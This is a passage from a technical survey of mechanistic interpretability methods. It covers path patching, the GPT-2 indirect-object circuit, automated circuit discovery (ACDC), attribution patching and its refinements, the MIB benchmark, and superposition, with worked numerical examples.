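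The 96% came from one favourable pair. Over all 56 ordered pairs of the eight tasks, the average was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Success depended on whether the two tasks had answers of a similar form. Adding a full stop to the capitalised words prevented transfer between two versions of the same task. Cheng and Zhang found the same best depth, about 30% of the way through the network, in four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, but they ran only ten trials per model.

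They conclude that the model spreads the identity of the task over the examples with little redundancy, but their noise test suggests more. Adding noise to the last token of the examples never reduced accuracy, whereas adding it to the first token of the new input reduced accuracy by 53% to 100% in layers 0 to 14. When a researcher replaces one answer, the other examples still show the original task, and the model can follow those. This is like the OR circuit, where corrupting one input has no effect while the other is intact. The sweeps also left out the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The failures therefore show that the two tested positions are insufficient on their own, but a single patch at the end of the prompt might still transfer the task.

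## Tracing the connections between components

Activation patching can show that two heads matter without showing whether one depends on the other. A head may score highly because it writes the answer directly into the residual stream, or because a later head depends on its output. To describe the mechanism, a researcher needs to know which of the important components feed into which others.

### Direct and indirect effects

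A component's direct effect is the change in the output when a researcher swaps the component's activation only in the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Its indirect effect is the change when the swap reaches only later components, which then pass the difference on. Both definitions here concern an edit to the component itself, whereas Vig and colleagues applied the same terms to an edit of the prompt and asked how much of that edit's effect passed through a component.

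Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate the idea with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. Writing out the whole computation gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input $x$:

$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

All four copies are equal in a normal run. Changing only $x_1$ gives the direct effect of $f_0$, and changing only $x_3$ gives the effect of $f_0$ through $f_1$.

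Suppose that $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(a) = \max(0, a-2)$, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 4. Corrupting $x_1$ lowers it to 2, and corrupting $x_3$ lowers it to 3. Activation patching of $f_0$ corrupts both and lowers the output to 1. The total effect of 3 is therefore the sum of a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 1, but activation patching gives only the total.

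The effects of different paths are not always additive. Corrupting $x_2$ alone also lowers the output by 1, but corrupting $x_2$ and $x_3$ together lowers it by only 1, because $f_1$ cannot fall below zero.

### Path patching

Path patching measures the influence of one component on another along a chosen route. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it for a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure has five steps:

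1. Run the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt, and save all activations from both.
2. Run the clean prompt again. Replace the sender's output with its corrupted value, freeze every other head at its clean value, and recompute the MLPs and normalisation steps.
3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace the receiver with the saved value, and recompute everything after it.
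5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route that passes through another head on the way to the receiver. The later heads are not frozen in step 4, so the test captures the changed receiver's full effect on the output. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. This effect includes routes through MLPs, because step 2 recomputes them. What counts as "direct" therefore depends on which components the researcher freezes.

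Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to test a whole set of paths at once. They feed the clean input to the paths that supposedly matter and a corrupted input to all the others. If the chosen paths account for the behaviour, the output should stay the same. With $G_H$ for this mixed run and $\delta$ for the distance between two outputs, the score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x_{\text{clean}}),\, G_H(x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{corrupted}}))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x_{\text{clean}}),\, G(x_{\text{corrupted}}))]}.$$

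They used it to test the standard account of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after the next "A". In this account, a head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer finds the token marked "A" and copies it. In a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, the paths in this account explained only 28.2% of what two induction heads contributed. Adding paths through the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing matches on several recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The remaining errors were often on words that had appeared earlier in the text. One of the two heads also promoted words that tend to be repeated, whether or not the preceding token matched, and including the paths for this raised the figure to 73.5%.

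In a network like the two-layer example, each extra layer doubles the number of paths, so nobody can test all the paths of a deep model one by one. Researchers usually test connections between pairs or groups of components instead.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification, for example completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. On prompts built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56. The corrupted prompts kept the grammar but used three unrelated names, so they had no single right answer.

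The search started at the logits and worked backwards. Each group of heads it found became the receivers for the next test. The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Function | Test that revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to a name and raise its logit | Direct effect on the logits |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | Direct effect on the logits |
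| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Effect on the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first | Effect on the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first | Effect on the S-inhibition heads' values and keys |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the word after it | Effect on the induction heads' keys |
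| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing | Direct effect on the logits after ablating the name movers |

Path patching showed which heads were connected, but finding out what they did took further experiments. To check whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's weights and converted the result into logits. For the name movers, the name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

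Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". That name comes early in the sentence, before "John" is repeated, so its keys probably carry little information about the task. They therefore traced the queries at the last token and found the four S-inhibition heads. Corrupting the connections from these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

Wang and colleagues also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that changed the repeated name, its position or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

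$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T.$$

$P$ is 1 if the heads carry the original position of the first "John" and −1 if they carry the position of "Mary". $T$ is 1 for the original repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for "Mary". The circuit relies more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself.

Ablating all three name movers at once unexpectedly reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, compensated. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model developed this redundancy because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Because heads can compensate in this way, the connections a search finds depend on which components are still working.

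The circuit also leaves the MLPs unexplained. Ablating any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is ablated. They used mean ablation, averaging over corrupted prompts from the same template.

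**Faithfulness** requires the circuit alone to perform like the full model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The gap was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. Later studies often use a ratio instead. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

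where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated one.

**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can fail this test. If two identical sub-circuits feed an OR gate, either of them reproduces the behaviour without the other. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

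$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $C$ contains only one of the two sub-circuits, removing it leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still has the other.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested its completeness on only some of them. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model produced only small differences between the two. But the circuit failed the hardest test, a search for the sets that produced the largest differences. These reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

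**Minimality** requires every component in the circuit to be necessary. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing $K$ first matters because a backup head may seem useless until the heads it replaces are gone. Every head passed, but the standard was low, as some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

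Faithfulness alone isn't enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit with only 13 heads, and no negative or backup name movers, had a faithfulness gap of just 0.1. This was smaller than the full circuit's gap, but removing random sets of heads easily showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that ranking by faithfulness can also put the worse of two automatically discovered circuits first.

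Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. If the model chooses a name by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model wrongly favoured "John" in 23.4% of cases, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account of how the model detects the repeated name.

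### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues chose each receiver by hand. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompts and the type of component, which can be as small as a neuron. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections when the components are heads and MLP blocks, with separate connections to each head's queries, keys and values.

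ACDC starts with the full model and works from the output towards the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming connections one at a time:

1. Replace the activation passing along the connection with its value from the corrupted run, while keeping all earlier removals in place.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions are from those of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
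3. Remove the connection permanently if the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, restore it.

With $G$ for the full model, $H$ for the current circuit and $H_{\text{new}}$ for the circuit without the connection, the rule for removal is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Because removals accumulate, the order of the tests can affect the result. At an OR gate, ACDC removes the first input it tests because the second is still intact. The second input then becomes necessary, so the final circuit contains only that input.

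A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the indirect-object task, a threshold of 0.0575 left nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. A threshold of about 0.004 left 443 connections. This larger circuit included the negative name movers, which the smaller one lacked, but also many heads outside the known circuit. A researcher who doesn't already know the correct circuit has no obvious way to choose between the two thresholds.

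Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which belonged to a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in that circuit, but only about a quarter of its 262 connections. Some of the missing connections may not matter, because Conmy and colleagues had reconstructed the circuit by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next. They warn that hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard for this reason.

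ACDC's results depended heavily on the choice of metric. Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and scored how well ACDC separated known circuit connections from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, it scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task and 0.85 on the number task. With each task's own measure of success, such as the logit difference, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46. One problem with such measures is that a circuit can outperform the full model on them, for example by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely.

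### The cost of testing every connection

ACDC runs a forward pass over the prompts for each connection it tests. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) measured between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour for ten behaviours in GPT-2 small. Nine of the resulting circuits had between 67 and 502 connections and a faithfulness of at least 0.9. For the tenth behaviour, recalling the capitals of countries, no threshold Khadka tried gave a faithfulness above 0.72.

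The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 XL has about eight times as many heads as GPT-2 small and, by the same count, about 2.2 million connections, nearly 70 times as many. Each pass also takes about 13 times as much computation, because the model has 13 times as many parameters.

Researchers have therefore largely replaced ACDC with two faster kinds of search. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) proposed one that uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection from a few passes, then keeps the highest-scoring connections. Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG, a refined version of this method, performed best on average across four tasks and four language models. They could test connections exactly, one at a time, only in the two smallest models.

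The other kind learns a mask, which gives each connection a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers to preserve the model's output while cutting as many connections as possible. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used this approach to search a 13-billion-parameter model on 32 H100 GPUs. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Edge Pruning's circuits in GPT-2 had less than half as many connections as those from ACDC or gradient scoring, at equal faithfulness. But in large models, even a very sparse circuit can have hundreds of connections, and explaining what they all do remains difficult.

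More recent methods combine the two. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the *MIB* benchmark. One successful entry averaged the scores of several gradient methods with those of a mask that started from gradient scores. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful across samples of the data. A third scored whole paths instead of single connections. It did very well on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small but far worse than the leading methods on the same task in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5.

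ACDC's circuits can still be smaller than those from gradient scoring. In Khadka's tests at a faithfulness of at least 0.9, ACDC needed 211 connections for the indirect-object task, while EAP-IG needed 1,000 or more. For the number task, ACDC needed 84 and EAP-IG needed 100. *CircuitKIT* (2026) rates ACDC much lower and reports that it took 24 to 133 times as much computation as the other methods tested. But that comparison required every method to return the same number of components, although ACDC selects connections and sets its own circuit size. In a small model, where the extra passes are practical, ACDC may still be the better choice for a researcher who wants the fewest connections to explain.

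## Using gradients to scan every component

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every activation it tests, so the number of passes depends on how finely a researcher divides the model. Suppose a model has $L$ layers, each with $H$ heads and $N$ neurons, and the prompt has $T$ tokens. For one pair of prompts, testing every head and neuron at every position takes the following number of passes, plus two to record the clean and corrupted runs.

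| Unit | Passes | GPT-2 small, 15-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | $LT$ | 180 |
| Attention heads | $LHT$ | 2,160 |
| Neurons | $LNT$ | 552,960 |

Averaging over 100 pairs of prompts would raise the last figure to 55 million. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

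### One backward pass for all components

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $m(a)$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one component's activation $a$ in the run that the researcher alters. If the activation in the other run is $a'$ and $\delta = a' - a$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$m(a+\delta) = m(a) + \delta \cdot \nabla_a m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

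Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a m.$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Each estimate then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. If an activation of two numbers changes by (0.5, −0.2) and its gradient is (4, 1), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The same kind of product can estimate the effects of changes to weights. The main extra requirement is memory to store the activations for the backward pass.

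In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates how much compute the method saves for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. Patching each of the model's 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, or 30,000 times less. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together and then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

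The estimates for components in the same layer add up, so an MLP block's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. As with exact patching, scores from different layers need not add up. Nanda found that the approximation works decently for small pieces such as head outputs but poorly for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes much more of the input to later layers.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

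Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching gives an important component a score near zero.

The first is saturated attention. The softmax function that produces attention weights is almost flat when one position has nearly all the weight, so the gradient there is tiny even if a large change would move the weight elsewhere. Suppose a head attends to either "Mary" or "John", and $s$ is its attention score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Its weight on "Mary" is then $1/(1+e^{-s})$. In the clean run $s = 8$ and the weight is 0.9997. Inserting the head's corrupted query lowers $s$ to −2 and the weight to 0.119. If moving all the attention from "Mary" to "John" would lower the logit difference by 3, the two calculations give

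$$\Delta = 3 \times (0.119 - 0.9997) = -2.64, \qquad \hat\Delta = 3 \times 0.000335 \times (-10) = -0.010.$$

The slope of the weight at $s = 8$ is 0.000335, so the estimate is about 260 times too small, and this query would end up near the bottom of the ranking. The estimate is much closer when restoring the clean query in the corrupted run. The slope at $s = -2$ is 0.105, which gives an estimate of 3.15 for a true effect of 2.64.

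The second situation arises when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

### The repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues developed AtP\*, a method that includes a fix for each failure. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example above, it would calculate the drop from 0.9997 to 0.119 and multiply it by 3, which gives the right answer. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

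To handle cancelling effects, the method repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If the indirect effect runs through one particular layer, blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect of 2.0. The method then sums the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and divides by $L - 1$, because blocking a component's own layer removes its direct effect. For the example in a 12-layer model, this gives (2.0 + 10 × 0.02 + 0)/11 = 0.2. This matches the true total only by coincidence, but the score just has to be high enough to put the component on the list for exact patching.

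Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes a researcher would need to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching in random order, patching random subsets and patching fixed blocks of components. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on carefully matched prompts.

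The repair for queries and keys accounted for most of the further improvement on attention components. The repair for cancellation corrected the estimates for a few neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated, including two with direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. It helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many pairs of prompts, because the cancellation tended to be specific to one pair. They therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair, only the query and key repair for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. Their tests measure how well the methods rank components, and they present no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the true ones.

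AtP\* can still miss components, so they added a statistical check:

1. Set aside the highest-ranked activations, for example the top 1,024.
2. Patch a random subset of the others all at once, and repeat this many times.
3. For each activation, compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't.
4. Use these differences to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any activation outside the top group, at a chosen level of confidence such as 99%.

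The check assumes that the effects of components are roughly additive. It takes relatively little compute when a researcher has many pairs of prompts, because each trial can use a different pair.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how accurately attribution patching estimates the sizes of effects, which the AtP\* tests left out. For the five components with the largest true effects, they calculated the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of true effects. Over 14 combinations of model and task, the error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69%. It was 15% to 22% on indirect object identification and 42% to 69% on factual recall.

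A head in layer 4 of GPT-2 that detects duplicate tokens had the 7th-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who confirmed only the top 20 would have missed it.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the second-order term in the Taylor expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$. They can compute this term for one component with one further backward pass, without writing out the whole matrix $H$. Adding it to the estimate moved the duplicate-token head up to 12th. Dividing its size by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score:

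$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

The head scored 1.32, well above the suggested warning level of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that level flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%. But it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

When the two activations are far apart, a single correction can overshoot. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, one correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each reduced the error to 18%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version cut the error on the same task from 20% to 3.5%.

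Errors on factual recall stayed between 32% and 64% in all five models, even with five steps. In theory, the estimate converges on the exact effect as the steps become smaller and more numerous. Errors this large mean either that the metric changes very abruptly along the way or that the estimate and the exact measurement differ in some respect other than curvature.

A correction that takes less compute uses exact patching itself. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on any one prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. They patch a small representative sample of components, take the median error and add it to the estimates for all the components they haven't patched. They use the remaining compute to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates.

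With 256 exact measurements per layer, this correction reduced the average error for neurons in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%, with measurements covering 1% of the neurons. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so the correction is useful for measuring the size of effects but adds little for a researcher who only wants to find the largest ones.

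### From components to connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy extended the estimate to connections in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), and their method is known as edge attribution patching. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, changing only what component $i$ sends to component $j$ changes the input $h_j$ by exactly $a'_i - a_i$. The estimated effect of the connection is therefore

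$$\hat\Delta_{i\to j} = (a'_i - a_i)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}.$$

The same two forward passes and one backward pass provide all the numbers for this formula. A researcher can score all the connections in GPT-2 small, about 32,000, with three passes per pair of prompts, whereas ACDC needed thousands.

Connections inherit the problem of flat gradients. A standard remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path between the two values instead of measuring it only at one end. The full integral is exact:

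$$m(a') - m(a) = \int_0^1 (a'-a)\cdot \nabla m\big(a + \alpha(a'-a)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a researcher measures the gradient at a few points. In the saturated head, $s$ moves from 8 to −2. Splitting this range into five equal intervals and taking their midpoints gives 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average slope at these points is 0.089, which gives an estimated effect of −2.68, close to the true −2.64. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also uses midpoints, and notes that the original implementation for circuits used the ends of the intervals. With the end points (6, 4, 2, 0 and −2), the estimate would be −2.88, also from five gradient measurements.

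Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) has two versions. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed one in 2024. It blends the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the whole model on each blend and averages the gradients. With five blends, it needs about five times as many gradient passes as plain edge attribution patching. The other version blends the activations inside the model one layer at a time, so the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers. Blending each head's activations separately would be more precise, but Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task in a model with 8 billion parameters.

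Blending the inputs changes all components together, so the result does not converge on the exact effect of a single patch, no matter how many blends a researcher uses. This may not be a disadvantage for finding circuits, because the researcher will eventually ablate thousands of connections at once.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The circuit track of *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares such methods by the circuits they produce. Its tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the easy and challenging sets of the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The track uses GPT-2 small only for indirect object identification, because the model fails the other tasks.

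Each method ranks the connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of all connections to 100%. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness ratio of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. The two metrics are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so it suits a researcher who wants to find the parts that support a behaviour. Higher is better, and the score can exceed 1 because a circuit may outperform the full model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the full model, and 0 is best. It suits a researcher who wants the whole mechanism, including parts that work against the behaviour.

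The table gives averages over the 11 combinations of task and model. It includes GIM, which is a newer method, and information flow routes. Information flow routes connect two components if the output of one resembles the input of the other, and they involve no intervention.

| Method | Backward passes per pair | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 0.27 | 0.72 |
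| Information flow routes | None | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Edge attribution patching | 1 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 5 per layer | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 5 | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 1 | 2.13 | Similar to EAP-IG |

The extra passes of EAP-IG improve CPR greatly but leave average CMD almost unchanged. The largest gain in CPR was on indirect object identification in Gemma-2, where blending the inputs raised it from 1.29 to 3.20. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, it raised CPR from 0.26 to 1.63 and lowered CMD from 0.16 to 0.03. On the challenging science questions, blending the inputs gave a slightly worse CMD than plain edge attribution patching. Scoring whole components instead of connections gave an average CMD of 0.38, partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections towards the circuit's size.

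Exact patching of single connections did not always give the best results. It had the best CMD on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but its CMD on the same task in Qwen-2.5 was 0.49. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it because it is so slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing many together.

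A further test used a small model trained to contain a known circuit, and measured how well each method separated that circuit's connections from the rest. A perfect score is 1 and chance is 0.5. EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81, the version with blended inputs scored 0.71, and exact patching scored 0.28, which is below chance. A good faithfulness score therefore does not guarantee that a method finds the right connections, although this evidence comes from a single artificial model.

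In the 2025 competition on the benchmark, the entry that averaged several gradient methods with a learned mask reached a CPR of 2.43 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Arad and colleagues report results for this entry on only the two smallest models.

### Changing the backward pass

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) reached its higher average with a single backward pass. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness that gradients share with exact patching. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with value 1 and ignores a third with value 0. Its output is 1. Lowering either token's score shifts attention to the other, so the output stays at 1. Both tokens look unimportant, as in the OR circuit,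 although suppressing both would change the output to 0. GIM flattens the attention weights when it calculates gradients, which approximates the effect of changing several scores at once.

GIM also corrects double counting. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the query and key weights are 4 and 5, the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient-based estimate is 360, because it includes the full change once through the query and once through the key. GIM halves the gradient at such products. Its third change treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant.

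RelP, a related method, also halves these gradients and holds the scaling factors constant, but it keeps the attention weights fixed too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that RelP was the best attribution method on *MIB*. It needed one backward pass, while the paper's version of integrated gradients needed ten. Edin and colleagues did not include RelP in their comparison, so their results do not show which of the two methods is better.

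The ranking changes again when the aim is to predict exact patching of single heads. Zhang and Wang found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tests. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for the plain method and 3% for their five-step correction. GIM estimates what happens when several interacting parts change together, so its estimates should differ from a measurement that changes only one. Researchers have good reason to use attribution patching with a correction to shortlist components for single patches, and GIM or RelP to find a faithful circuit.

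### Screening by gradient, confirming by patching

None of these estimates is reliable enough to report as a causal effect. Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and the working routine treats it as one:

1. Choose the prompts, the metric and the direction of patching, and use the same ones for the estimates and the exact tests.
2. Run attribution patching on every pair, and average the absolute values so that opposite effects on different prompts don't cancel out.
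3. Patch the highest-ranked components exactly, one at a time, and discard those with little effect.
4. Look for missed components by patching random subsets of the rest, or by computing the second-order term for components with unreliable estimates.

For the neurons of GPT-2 small on a 15-token prompt, confirming the top 1,000 activations takes about 1,000 passes, instead of the 552,960 needed to test every activation. The third step removes components whose effects the gradient overestimated. The fourth is needed because the third cannot recover components whose effects were underestimated. For whole layers, Kramár and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to skip the gradient and patch exactly, because there are fewer units to test and the approximation is less reliable.

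Exact tests are also necessary because the estimates are more accurate for some models than for others. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) used this routine on two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and estimated the effect of the residual stream in each layer of the part that generates movements. They then patched the layers the estimates picked out. The estimates closely tracked the results of exact patching in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5.

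## Tracing units smaller than heads and layers

Most of the experiments so far measure the effect of a whole head, block or layer, which can be too large a unit to explain a behaviour. Patching a head replaces its whole output, even if the head carries several signals. Wang and colleagues could separate the two signals in the S-inhibition heads, a name and its position, only because they had a guess about each and could write prompts that changed one without the other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues add in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that large components play many unrelated roles in different texts.

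### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Single neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons.

Suppose a model stores three concepts in two neurons, using the directions

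$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

A later layer reads a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only concept 1 is present, the three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer reads concept 1 at full strength and the other two as zero. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer reads each of the two at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. Ablating the first neuron would disturb all three concepts, so a researcher could not attribute the effect to any one of them.

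A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If two neurons represent two concepts along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles and don't interfere. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each concept its own axis. No rotation can do this for three concepts in two dimensions, so a researcher needs to list more directions than there are neurons.

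### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search looks for a suitable rotation by training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. The researcher begins with a hypothesis about a variable the model computes, such as whether two objects in the prompt are the same, and with a small causal model that predicts the right output for each value of that variable. The search then works as follows:

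1. Choose a place in the model and a number of dimensions, $k$.
2. Run two prompts, a base and a source, and save the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at that place.
3. Rotate both activations with a matrix $R$, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and finish the base run.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction for the base prompt when the variable takes its value from the source.
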